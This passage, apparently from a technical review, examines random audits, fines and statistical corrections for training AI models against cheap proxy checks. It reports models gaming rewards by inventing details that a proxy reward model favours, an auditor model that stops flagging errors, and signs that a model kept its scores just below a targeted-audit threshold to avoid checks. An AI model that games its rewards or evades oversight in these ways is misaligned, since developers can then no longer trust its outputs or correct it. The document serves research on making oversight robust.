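The solver's compliance depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Suppose Ω = 0.1, *F* = 1, *c* = 1, *k* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.2. Then the auditor checks 10% of answers, and the solver complies 75% of the time. Raising the solver's fine *F* to 5 cuts the audit rate to 2% and leaves compliance at 75%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch, *c*, to 4 increases compliance to 93%.

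Two learning models may never reach this equilibrium. Their behaviour can go round in circles, as in the shop's inspection game, and the paper offers no guarantee that it settles. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training, with the aim of keeping the solver honest while audits stay rare. They use a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose value is uncertain:

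1. The controller picks one of eight reward profiles. One profile pays the solver more for declining to answer, for example, and another pays the auditor more for catching errors.
2. The solver trains under that profile while the auditor stays fixed, and then the auditor trains while the solver stays fixed.
3. The software tests both on held-out tasks and scores the results: 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong answer that it catches, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong answer that it misses.
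4. The controller updates its estimate of the profile's value, giving recent results more weight, and picks again. It favours profiles that have scored well but continues to try uncertain ones.

In the experiment, both models started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for coding. The solver wrote a Python program or declined. The auditor then wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail, or declined. Training ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 steps for the solver and 75 for the auditor.

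The researchers compared this with three alternatives. "Fixed binary" trained both models with rewards of 0 or 1, "fixed default" kept one of the eight profiles throughout, and "solver only" gave all 150 steps per round to the solver. They measured hallucination as the share of all attempts, including those the solver declined, in which it submitted a wrong program.

| Training | Hallucinations, held-out tasks | Hallucinations, LiveCodeBench |
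|---|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% | 56.8% |
| Fixed binary | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Fixed default | 59.8% | – |
| Solver only | 62.2% | – |

The rate on held-out tasks was 52% lower than with the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, it was 32% lower than with fixed binary rewards.

The fixed-default run showed the incentive problem in practice. As the solver improved, the auditor had less to gain from looking for errors. By round 46, it declined to challenge 99.7% of the time, and wrong answers went through.

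Much of the improvement came from the trained solver declining to answer, mostly on tasks it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt every task, it failed 86% of the held-out tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all held-out tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 99% and 85%. However, it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the fixed-binary solver and also scored lower there on the researchers' own scale. In another test, a solver trained alone with a small reward for declining declined 97.5% of held-out tasks.

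Each method was trained once, and the bandit's choices may not have caused the improvement. Its final estimates for the eight profiles ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and the default profile ranked third, although keeping that profile throughout worked badly. Switching between profiles may have helped more than finding a good one. The main comparison does not include a run that switched at random, which would test this.

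The experiment also did not reduce grading, because the software ran the correct tests on every program to assign rewards. The results are therefore about incentives, not about what a developer can save by auditing a sample.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that would reduce grading. A cheap auditor screens every answer, and an expensive judge reviews the answers it flags plus a random share of the rest. Suppose the auditor flags 60% of faulty systems in the shop and 10% of sound ones, and the judge also reviews 5% of unflagged systems. A faulty system then reaches the judge 62% of the time. If the judge detects 90% of faults and never marks sound work as faulty, a fine of 0.18 is enough to deter a shortcut worth 0.1. If the auditor stops flagging, only the 5% random review remains, and the fine has to rise to about 2.2.

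The random review also exposes faults that the auditor missed, so the developer can penalise the auditor for not reporting them. The economist David Rahman (2012) suggests a related approach, in which violations are occasionally planted to test whether the monitor reports them. In the shop, the developer could plant a few systems with known faults.

### Learning from fines actually received

Becker's offender knows the fine and calculates whether to risk it, but a model in training usually does neither. The online essay *alignment as equilibrium design* likewise bases its comparison with Becker on which behaviours training reinforces, which does not require a model to deliberate like a rational offender. A capable agent could reason about an audit policy in its instructions, but training reinforces that reasoning only if it leads to higher rewards.

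The fines therefore have an effect only when the model receives them. Suppose all 16 attempts in a batch take the shop's shortcut. With a fine of 1 and an 11% audit rate, there is a 19% chance that none of them is fined. With a fine of 5 and a 2.2% rate, the chance is 72%, and with a fine of 50 it is 97%. The expected fine is the same in all three cases, but in the last one almost every batch trains the model as if the shortcut were allowed. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Becker's prediction in training and found that frequent audits with mild fines worked better than rare audits with severe ones.

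In GRPO, the size of the fine may not matter. If eight attempts in a group all earn 1 from the checks and one of them is fined, its advantage is −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, whether the fine is 0.5 or 50. This is because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the fine. A developer who audits a fifth as often and fines five times as much therefore discourages the shortcut only about a fifth as strongly on average. Some versions of GRPO skip the division, and in those the size of the fine does matter.

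The effect of a fine also depends on the other attempts in the group. If four of the eight were careful and four took the shortcut, a fine on one shortcut gives the careful attempts a total advantage of +1.5 and the shortcuts −1.5, so the update favours careful work. If all eight took the shortcut, the update discourages the one that was fined and reinforces the other seven, so the total advantage for taking the shortcut is zero. Even a perfectly accurate audit with a very large fine cannot steer the model toward careful work if the model never tries it.

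## Grading a random fraction of tasks: estimates, variance and sample size

Besides using random audits to impose penalties, a developer who draws the sample properly can estimate from the few graded attempts how the ungraded ones would have scored. Training can use that estimate in place of full grading. The idea predates the 2026 experiments by about a decade.

### Christiano's two proposals

In 2016, Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was studying how people could supervise AI systems that make decisions faster than anyone can check them. He said that a good evaluation could take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*).

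One of his proposals was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent works through many episodes, but the training software reveals the true reward in only a small share of them, for example by giving each episode the same fixed chance of being graded. The agent still has to do well in all of them. Training on the graded episodes alone would work, but if the software grades one episode in ten, the model learns nothing from the other nine. The hope was that the agent could learn almost as fast as if every episode were graded, by using easily measured signals that predict the true reward. A cleaning robot could learn that visible dirt usually predicts a person's verdict on the room. If the robot hid the mess under a rug, visible dirt would no longer predict the verdict, and the occasional true grade would reveal this. When developers split a long task, the subtask checks serve as the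 easily measured signals.

His other proposal was counterfactual oversight. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post from Christiano's blog, describes a system that, whenever it needs a person's judgement, consults the person with a small probability, say 0.001%. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. A system that makes a million decisions a day would ask about ten questions, and the person could spend hours on each. The probability has to stay above zero because the predictor needs data and the people need practice.

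When developers use the method for training, they draw the attempts to grade after the system has acted, because an earlier draw can leak, as with the shop's preloaded orders. Any finished attempt can then become training data, so the graded work resembles the ungraded work. Suppose the developer instead decides in advance to grade only migrations for small shops, because their orders replay quickly. Small shops make up 80% of attempts and have an accepted-error rate of 10%, while large shops have a rate of 65%. The overall rate is 21%, but grading only small shops gives an estimate of about 10%, however many are graded. A random draw from all finished attempts gives 21% on average.

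Random auditing can still take a long time to reach a new kind of case. If a new kind of shop makes up 1% of attempts and the software audits 5% of all work, the first audit of such a shop comes after 2,000 attempts on average. Christiano thought less demanding precautions would usually be enough, and valued counterfactual oversight mainly as a robust solution for extreme cases.

### Inverse-probability weighting

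The shop's developer wants each accepted error to lose 1 point, which would bring its reward down from 1 to 0. With inverse-probability weighting, as in projected audit correction, a faulty system loses 1/*p* when audited and nothing otherwise. The average loss is *p* × 1/*p* = 1, the same as with full grading. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that mean, is

*p* × (1/*p*)² − 1² = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

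The chance that a batch of 64 attempts yields no caught errors is (1 − 0.21*p*)⁶⁴ at the shop's error rate of 21%.

| Audit probability *p* | Deduction when caught | Resulting reward | Variance | Batches with no error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | −19 | 19 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 10 | −9 | 9 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 5 | −4 | 4 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An average batch contains 13.4 accepted errors, so the deductions should total 13.4. With *p* at 0.05, the total is right on average but never close in any single batch, because it is 0 in about half of all batches, 20 in about a third, and 40 or more in the rest.

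Over a long period, rare audits need only a little more grading than frequent ones, but they spread it over many more batches. If the software audits only accepted work, reducing the audit noise to 10% of the total takes about 370 audits over roughly 140 batches at *p* = 0.05, and about 310 audits over 30 batches at *p* = 0.2. Training updates the model after every batch, so the model may have changed a great deal by the time the errors in the deductions average out. This may be part of the reason Wang and colleagues got better results from frequent, mild fines.

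At *p* = 0.05, deducting only 1 point for each caught error would cut the noise by a factor of 20, but it would also shrink the correction by the same factor.

Weighting also requires a training method that preserves the size of the deductions. GRPO largely cancels the weighting because it divides by the group's standard deviation. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* proves that without this division, the average update depends only on each attempt's audit probability multiplied by its deduction. Correlation between the audit draws affects only the noise. The software can therefore audit exactly 10 of a batch's 52 accepted systems instead of drawing separately for each. If 13 of the 52 are faulty, auditing exactly 10 lowers the chance of catching none of them from about 6% to 4%.

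The developer sets *p*, but may not know how likely an audit is to reveal a particular fault. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. In the paper's example, an agent writes essays using a library too large for its overseer to search for plagiarism. Suppose the overseer reads 10 of 1,000 books. Copying from one book has a 1% chance of detection, so a penalty of 100 averages 1 point. If the same passage appears in five books, the chance is about 5% and the average penalty is about 5 points. To reduce the risk of accidental overlap, an agent would therefore avoid popular subjects, and Saunders describes one that writes about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare. It would also favour work whose faults, if any, are hard to find. Saunders suggests adjusting the penalty to an estimate of the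 actual chance, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### How many clean audits rule out a failure rate

To train against failures, graders must detect them often enough to affect the updates. Measuring the failure rate, however, requires a fixed model, and the precision of the estimate depends more on the number of attempts graded than on the fraction graded.

If a share *r* of accepted systems is faulty, the chance that *n* random audits all come back clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *r* with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough clean audits to bring this chance down to 5%:

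*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *r*).

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Grading in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,160 units |
| 5% | 59 | 2,360 units |
| 1% | 299 | 11,960 units |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 119,800 units |

Because ln 0.05 is about −3, a developer who sees no failures in *n* audits can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Financial auditors plan "discovery samples" the same way. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 audits if none fail. A developer who wants to allow one failure needs 473, and has to choose that plan before seeing the results.

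Whether a 5% audit rate is enough therefore depends on the number of accepted systems. If the developer audits 5% of 6,000 accepted systems, or 300, and finds no faults, the failure rate is probably below 1%. If there are only 400 accepted systems, 20 audits without a fault rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

For long tasks, the attempts may be the main expense. At the $200 per attempt used earlier for SWE-Marathon, 299 attempts would cost about $60,000 before grading. Shorter benchmarks are cheaper, but their cost is not negligible. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the bug-fixing benchmark, cost between $715 and $935 with three frontier models.

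Training audits don't reliably measure the final model, because the model changes after each batch. At *p* = 0.05, the shop would need about 115 batches to collect 299 audits. Even if all of them were clean, the result would apply to the average of about 115 models, and the latest could be worse. The developer should stop training, run the final model on fresh tasks and grade a random sample.

Even then, the sample can be less informative than its size suggests. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) simulated eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with ten tasks each. Tasks from the same repository tend to succeed or fail together, so an analysis that treated all 400 as independent wrongly found a difference between systems in 19% of runs. Treating each repository as a unit reduced this to 3.5%. For the same reason, 299 clean migrations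 from 30 shops are weaker evidence than 299 that each come from a different shop.

Developers also tend to check results as they arrive and stop once they look convincing. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals are valid for one look at a sample of fixed size. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated them after every episode, up to 3,000 episodes, the intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of runs. Their alternative works like a series of bets:

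1. For each possible success rate, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that this rate is wrong.
2. After each episode, the software updates the gambler's wealth, using the audit result if there is one.
3. If the rate is right, the bets are fair, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%.
4. The software rules out every rate against which the gambler has reached 20 units.

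The remaining rates form an interval that stays valid however often the developer checks the results and whenever the audits stop. It contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of runs. But at the end it was wider on average than the ordinary interval, so a firm conclusion may take more audits.

### Using predictions for ungraded work

A developer can reduce the noise without more audits by predicting the grade of every attempt. The software uses the prediction for unaudited work and corrects it when there is an audit:

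estimate = prediction + (1/*p*) × (grade − prediction) if audited, and

estimate = prediction otherwise.

This estimate equals the true grade when averaged over the draw, whatever the prediction was. Statisticians call the method augmented inverse-probability weighting. The variance for one attempt is (grade − prediction)² × (1 − *p*)/*p*, so the estimate is noisier when the prediction is further off.

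The shop's weighted deduction is a simple case. The four subtask checks predict 1 for every system that passes them, and an audit corrects the prediction if the system fails. A better predictor might be a language model that reads the code and estimates the chance that the system works. Suppose a good predictor gives working systems 0.9 and faulty accepted systems 0.2. A misleading one gives working systems 0.5 and faulty accepted ones 0.9, perhaps because the faulty code is simpler and looks tidier. Both give rejected systems 0. The table shows the estimated number of working systems in 100 attempts when the true number is 60, with noise given as one standard deviation.

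| Prediction | Estimate without audits | Noise with audits, *p* = 0.05 | Noise with audits, *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, whole-task grades only | – | ±34 | ±15 |
| Subtask checks | 81 | ±20 | ±9 |
| Good predictor | 58 | ±5 | ±2 |
| Misleading predictor | 49 | ±25 | ±11 |

With audits, the estimates in every row average 60. The good predictor with 5% of the work audited is more precise than the subtask checks with 20% audited. The misleading predictor adds noise but no bias, so at worst the developer needs more audits to reach the same precision. Without audits, its estimate stays at 49 however many attempts the developer adds.

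An uncorrected bias is more harmful in training than in measurement, because training reinforces whatever the predictor overrates. The misleading predictor would give faulty systems a reward of 0.9 and working ones 0.5, so training would push the model toward producing faulty systems. With the correction at *p* = 0.05, a faulty system gets 0.9 when unaudited and 0.9 − 20 × 0.9 = −17.1 when audited, which averages to the correct reward of 0. However, such large, rare penalties make the updates noisy again.

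The predictor must not be trained on an attempt's grade before predicting it, a condition that is easy to miss. If it has memorised the grades of audited attempts, its predictions match them exactly, so the correction is zero and its errors on unaudited attempts remain uncorrected. Ameur and colleagues avoid this by dividing the attempts into groups and predicting each group's grades with a model fitted to the other groups.

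### What random labels add to an AI judge

The simulations by Ameur and colleagues concern a common way of correcting an AI judge's grades. Developers estimate the judge's error rates once, on runs that experts have labelled, and use those rates to correct every agent's scores. This fails if the judge's error rates differ between kinds of run, and an earlier analysis that the paper cites suggests that they depend heavily on length. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84–88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of web tasks, but only 18–48% among the longest. An agent that works in long runs would therefore look worse than it is.

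In a simulation with four agents, applying the same correction to all of them gave estimates that were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked them correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates that combined the judge's verdicts with a random sample of expert labels had a bias below 0.3 points.

A more detailed correction needs many expert labels. In another simulation, the researchers sorted runs into 48 categories by length, type of task and amount of tool use, and estimated the judge's error rates in each. With 600 expert labels from other runs, the categories with enough labels covered only 21% of the runs they wanted to measure, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.188 on average. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 0.077. When experts instead labelled a random 12% of the runs being measured, the prediction-assisted estimate was off by only 0.018 to 0.020.

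The paper does not report how many runs the 12% came from, so the result can't be read as a ninefold improvement for the same number of labels. The data were also partly artificial. But the comparison shows the advantage of drawing labels from the work in question. Even 4,800 labels left some kinds of run poorly covered, whereas a random sample contains each kind in about the right proportion.

Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem. If a judge is right 90% of the time, a majority vote among three independent calls to it is right 97% of the time. But if the judge is right on only 40% of long runs, the majority is right on 35%. Different judges can also make the same mistakes. As the overlap between three judges' mistakes grew in the simulation, the error of an estimate based on the judges alone rose from 0.0085 to 0.034, while a random 10% audit kept the error below 0.01.

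Auditing every run at the same rate gave only about 8% more variance than the best possible plan, which audits more often where the outcome is uncertain and weights each result according to that run's audit probability. A two-stage method, which used a first sample to decide where to audit more often, removed most of this difference, but only with hundreds of thousands of runs. Every run must also keep some chance of an audit, because weighting can't make up for failures in work that the software never checks.

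### Predictions without a sampled correction

Some methods use predictions alone. EarlyEval stops an agent's benchmark run as soon as the result looks clear. One small classifier detects signs of success and another detects signs of failure, such as an agent repeatedly making the same edit and getting the same error. Shi and colleagues trained both on past runs by other agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the method stopped about 35% of runs early with 95% accuracy and saved 26% of the steps. The measured success rates shifted by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents barely changed.

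The shift is small partly because the predictor scores only the easy cases. If 5% of the stopped runs get the wrong score, less than 2% of all runs are affected. The evaluated agents also had no incentive to mislead the classifiers. An agent trained on these predictions would get reward for whatever looks like success, so the predictions might be less accurate for it than for existing agents. A developer could guard against this by letting a random share of the runs that would be stopped continue to the end and applying the weighted correction.

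Learned reward models rely on the same kind of prediction. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, another post by Christiano, suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the main system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) put a version of this into practice. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a model trained to predict their preferences supplied the reward. Agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. The researchers used the labels to train the predictor but did not correct individual rewards with a weighted sample, so the predictor's mistakes directly affected the agent's training.

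Developers then trained chatbots with learned reward models, and later turned to automatic checks for work that software can test, such as mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the main advantage of these checks is that they avoid reward-model error, and that their one remaining weakness is that they can accept errors.

Developers now often use an AI judge with a rubric to grade work that no program can fully test. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. The paper uses a cheaper judge for the training rewards and a stronger, "golden" one to evaluate the trained model on separate tasks. This keeps training and measurement apart, but the stronger judge has no influence on the rewards. If its evaluation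 shows that training has gone wrong, the developer finds out after the updates and has to change the cheaper judge or train again.

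## An experiment with equal expected fines: frequent mild audits against rare severe ones

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published the experiment behind the finding that frequent, mild fines work better than rare, severe ones. They trained a small chat model at three audit rates with the same expected fine. The model answered ordinary chat requests, so there were no parts to assemble. A cheap grader replaced the subtask checks, and a stronger one replaced the whole-task grade.

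### The two graders and the audited reward

The Qwen model had between 1 and 2 billion parameters and had already learned to answer requests by training on 100,000 example conversations. It then trained for 600 steps, writing eight responses to each of 64 prompts per step, or about 307,000 responses over a full run.

A "proxy" reward model from the same family, trained on about 3,000 pairs of responses, scored every response. Two stronger "gold" reward models did the auditing, and their average score counted as true quality. Both belong to the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which was trained on 26 million comparisons labelled by people and language models.

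Let *z*ₚ be a response's proxy reward and *z*₉ its gold reward, both in standard deviations. The response's "rent", ρ = *z*ₚ − *z*₉, is the reward it gets beyond what its true quality justifies. One test prompt asked about the provisions of the Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014, which does not exist. Before reinforcement learning, the proxy scored responses that made up details 0.5 to 0.7 higher than those that admitted uncertainty, while the gold models scored them 0.8 to 1.1 lower. Making up details therefore increased rent by about 1.5, and models trained on this proxy alone learned to do it in at least 97% of such tests.

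An unaudited response earns its proxy reward. An audit takes back the rent, and adds a fine if the rent exceeds a tolerance:

audited reward = *z*ₚ − ρ − fine = *z*₉ − fine.

There is no fine for rent within the tolerance, and *F* sets the size of the fine for rent beyond it. Some tolerance makes sense because the proxy's scores correlate with the gold scores at only 0.71, so even a model that has never exploited the proxy will sometimes earn a little rent by chance.

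Wang and colleagues call the first deduction a back tax, after the unpaid tax that an evader owes before any penalty. With a back tax and no fine, the average reward is *z*ₚ − *p*ρ. Auditing every response without a fine is the same as training on the gold reward.

### What the experiment tested

The three main conditions paired audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% with fines of 50, 20 and 5, so the expected fine, *p* times *F*, was always 1. Each condition had three runs with different random seeds. If only the expected fine matters, as in Becker's model for risk-neutral people, all three conditions should deter equally well. The same prediction is natural for reinforcement learning because it aims to raise the average reward.

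Studies of people disagree about whether the certainty or the severity of punishment deters more. In *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes from research on crime that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. But in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2009), 139 students chose repeatedly between paying to comply with a rule and risking a fine, and raising the fine deterred them more than an equivalent rise in the chance of inspection. Most of them were risk-averse, which would explain the result. A model in training has no such attitude to risk, so any difference between the three conditions needs another explanation.

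Wang and colleagues chose the expected fine of 1 from pilot runs of 150 steps. Without audits, average rent reached 0.264, while training on the gold reward brought it to −0.091. Expected fines of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 closed 17%, 20% and 44% of that gap. They had decided to use a value that closed between 25% and 75%, and only 1 did. The main experiment tested no other value. A larger expected fine might make rare audits sufficient, or it might make their noise worse.

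The gold models had influenced the training, so their scores were no longer a neutral measure of the result. Two Gemma 4 language models therefore compared each trained model's responses to 300 prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rate is how often they chose the trained model's response, so 0.5 would mean no improvement. The analysis plan, fixed in advance, counted a clearly positive slope of win rate against audit rate as evidence for certainty. A slope whose whole interval lay within ±0.03 would have counted as consistent with Becker.

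### Better judged quality with frequent audits

The win rate rose by 0.039 for every tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.065. Each judge alone gave nearly the same slope.

| Training | Audits per run | Win rate | Gold reward | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | 0.666 | 1.67 | 0.41 |
| 2% audited, fine 50 | 6,100 | 0.672 | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| 5% audited, fine 20 | 15,400 | 0.709 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
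| 20% audited, fine 5 | 61,400 | 0.714 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| 5% audited, back tax only | 15,400 | 0.680 | 1.73 | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits, fine 20 | 25,200 | 0.731 | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every response | 307,200 | 0.757 | 2.24 | −0.26 |

The capture index is the share of the gain in proxy reward that a gain in gold reward does not match:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward ÷ gain in proxy reward).

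If training raises the proxy reward by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. It is negative when the gold reward rises more than the proxy reward.

The rarest audits halved the index but barely changed the win rate. The index can fall because the gold reward rises more or because the proxy reward rises less, and here the gold reward hardly changed. The severe fines stopped the model from collecting much of its rent but did not noticeably improve its responses, so a developer who tracked only the index would have thought the audits were a success.

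Almost all of the improvement in the win rate came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits and added 0.005 to the win rate, well within the variation between seeds. These results are therefore a reason to prefer 5% to 2%, but they provide little evidence about whether to go higher.

The step from 2% to 5% also appears only in the judges' verdicts. Gold reward and capture index were practically the same at both rates. The two measures disagreed elsewhere too. When the reward was the lower of two proxies' scores, with no audits, the gold reward rose to 1.78 but the win rate fell to 0.614. (A penalty on long responses did no better, at 0.604.)

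None of these graders is reliably correct. Liu and colleagues report that the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 70.6 out of 100 on a benchmark of real human preferences. The two Gemma judges agreed on 88% of the pairs from the audit runs. A whole-task grade based on replaying real orders, like the shop's, would leave less doubt.

### Why rare, large fines may have taught less

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. They trained with REINFORCE leave-one-out, a relative of GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this method's baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues did not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, so large fines kept their full size. The lowest advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with 20% audited and −28.7 with 2% audited.

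Suppose all eight responses to a prompt make up details and earn the same proxy reward, and an audit deducts 28 from the reward of one response. That response gets an advantage of −28, and the other seven get +4 each. The update strongly discourages one made-up answer and reinforces the other seven. With a deduction of 7, the advantages are −7 and +1.

The rare fines also reach few prompts. If the software audits each response independently with a 2% probability, it audits about 10 of the 512 responses in a step, and 85% of prompts have no audited response. With a 20% probability, only 17% of prompts have none.

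This explanation is plausible but untested, because no condition changed the noise while keeping the audit rate and fine the same. Larger batches at the 2% rate would have done so.

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks an update when its gradient exceeds a limit, may also have contributed. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a guide to the settings of the training software used here, gives a default limit of 1.0, and Wang and colleagues do not report changing it. If one large fine makes a gradient eight times the limit, clipping divides the whole gradient by eight, which reduces the effect of both the fine and the other 63 prompts in the batch. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* points out that audits with the same average gradient need not change the model equally once clipping or an adaptive optimizer is involved, so equal expected fines may not have put equal expected pressure on the model.

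### Separating the fine from the extra gold reward

Frequent audits also put more gold reward into training. For a made-up answer with 1.5 units of rent, the back tax averages 0.03 at an audit rate of 2% and 0.30 at 20%. This is added to the fine, so total deductions differed across the three conditions even though expected fines were equal.

Wang and colleagues also ran audits at 5% with the back tax but no fine. The win rate was 0.680, which is 0.014 higher than with no audits. Adding the fine of 20 raised it to 0.709. The fine therefore accounts for about two thirds of the improvement at this audit rate, although the runs with the fine varied by 0.019 between seeds.

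The control does not measure the back tax's effect at other audit rates. If that effect grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would be 0.056 at 20%, more than the improvement of 0.048 measured there. It probably grows more slowly, since training entirely on the gold reward improved the win rate by only 0.091. But the back tax could still account for much of the result at 20%, and the slope of 0.039 combines its effect with the effect of more frequent fines. Runs without fines at 2% and 20% would separate the two effects.

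A small amount of reliable grading had a much larger effect in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), which trained a model on school mathematics and had it judge its own answers. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. In long runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to use phrases such as "the only logical conclusion". Showing the judge the true answer on 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, while showing it on only 1% led to a slight decline.

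The logarithm in the reward may have worked like a fine, although there was no explicit one. If the judge has the true answer and gives a wrong solution a 0.1% chance of being correct, the reward is −6.9, compared with nearly 0 for a solution it accepts. The judge also had the true answer for every response to a chosen prompt, so the update could compare right and wrong answers directly. By contrast, a random audit of one response in eight leaves the other seven with their proxy rewards.

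### Targeted audits and the incentive to stay below a threshold

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing the responses that looked most suspicious. They scored each response with a second proxy, from the Llama family, and audited it if the two proxies' scores differed by more than a threshold. They set the threshold so that it would select 5% of the original model's responses.

Random auditing at 5% raised the win rate by 0.0028 per thousand audits, and targeted auditing raised it by 0.0026. The paper concludes that the two are equally efficient, but random auditing becomes much less efficient at higher rates, with a gain of only about 0.0008 per thousand audits at 20%. Targeted auditing used fewer than half as many audits as random auditing at 20% and had a higher win rate, 0.731 against 0.714. A random run with the same number of audits as the targeted one would have been a fairer comparison.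 The targeted runs' win rate was 0.023 higher than that of random auditing at 5%, but the interval for this difference, −0.010 to 0.053, includes zero.

Targeting the audits made their cost harder to predict. As the model changed during training, the proxies disagreed more often, and the share of responses audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. In the shop, where each whole-task grade costs 40 units, a similar rise would increase the grading bill by almost two thirds. Random auditing keeps the audited share fixed even as the model changes.

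A fixed threshold also gives the model a reason to produce responses that fall just below it. Economists look for the same behaviour in tax records, where firms may report earnings just under the level at which a higher tax begins. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews the methods for measuring it. Wang and colleagues applied one of them to training for the first time:

1. They collected the disagreement scores of all responses after step 100 and counted how many fell into each narrow band near the threshold.
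2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a window just below the threshold.
3. They compared the number of scores in the window with the number that the curve predicted.

The window contained 3.7% more scores than the curve predicted. The same test on a run with random audits, where there was no threshold to avoid, found an excess of 0.1%. The difference was 3.6 percentage points, with an interval of −0.2 to 7.6, so chance could explain it.

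The estimate also depends on the curve. Development Impact's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* explains that the method assumes the distribution would be smooth without avoidance and that any movement stays close to the threshold. Researchers usually repeat the test with other windows and curves to see whether the excess remains. Here, the audit rate rose, so any avoidance was too small to lower it. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, might learn to avoid audits better. Randomly auditing some responses below the threshold would weaken the incentive to stay there.

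### Applying the audit rates to long tasks

For a developer training agents on split tasks, the number of audits in each batch may matter more than the audit rate. At 5%, a batch of 512 chat responses contains about 26 audits. A batch of 64 shop migrations would contain about three, and a batch of 16 would have no audits 44% of the time. If rare audits did poorly because of noise, a 5% rate could also do poorly with such small batches. To get about 26 audits from a batch of 64, the developer would have to audit 40% of it.

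The fines would also work differently. A chat response can earn a little rent or a lot, but the shop's whole-task grade is only pass or fail and doesn't show which part of the system to fine.

Larger models may also respond differently. All the audit runs used the small Qwen model, with one proxy and one expected fine. The paper examined public models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but only to see whether they had picked up habits such as heavy formatting.

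## An experiment with a limited grading budget: which work to check and what to deduct

A developer who can grade only some attempts can waste much of the grading budget by choosing them at random. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* compares random audits with a rule that starts with the tasks on which the fewest attempts passed. In its main comparison, with the same audit rate and penalty, the rule removed almost all accepted errors, while random audits left many.

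The researchers, at Tsinghua University and Virginia Tech, trained small models on single coding problems, so there were no parts to assemble. A check that was easy to run but that the model could tamper with replaced the subtask checks, and a strict check replaced the whole-task grade.

### Paying a caught error less than a failure

Let *a* be the reward for passing the cheap check and *b* the reward for failing it. When an audit catches an error that passed the check, the paper recommends giving it a reward of 2*b* − *a*, which is as far below *b* as *a* is above it. The paper calls this the reflected penalty. The obvious alternative is to give it *b*, like any other failed attempt.

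Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the reflected penalty is −1. A group of four attempts contains one accepted error and three rejected attempts. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group mean.

| | No audit | Caught error gets *b* = 0 | Caught error gets 2*b* − *a* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted error | +0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Each rejected attempt | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

If the caught error gets 0, all four rewards are equal and the group drops out of the update, so the model learns neither to make the error nor to avoid it from this group. If the error gets −1, the update is the exact opposite of the unaudited one, even if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Because the software audits only some groups, errors in the others still earn positive advantages, which giving the caught error 0 cannot offset.

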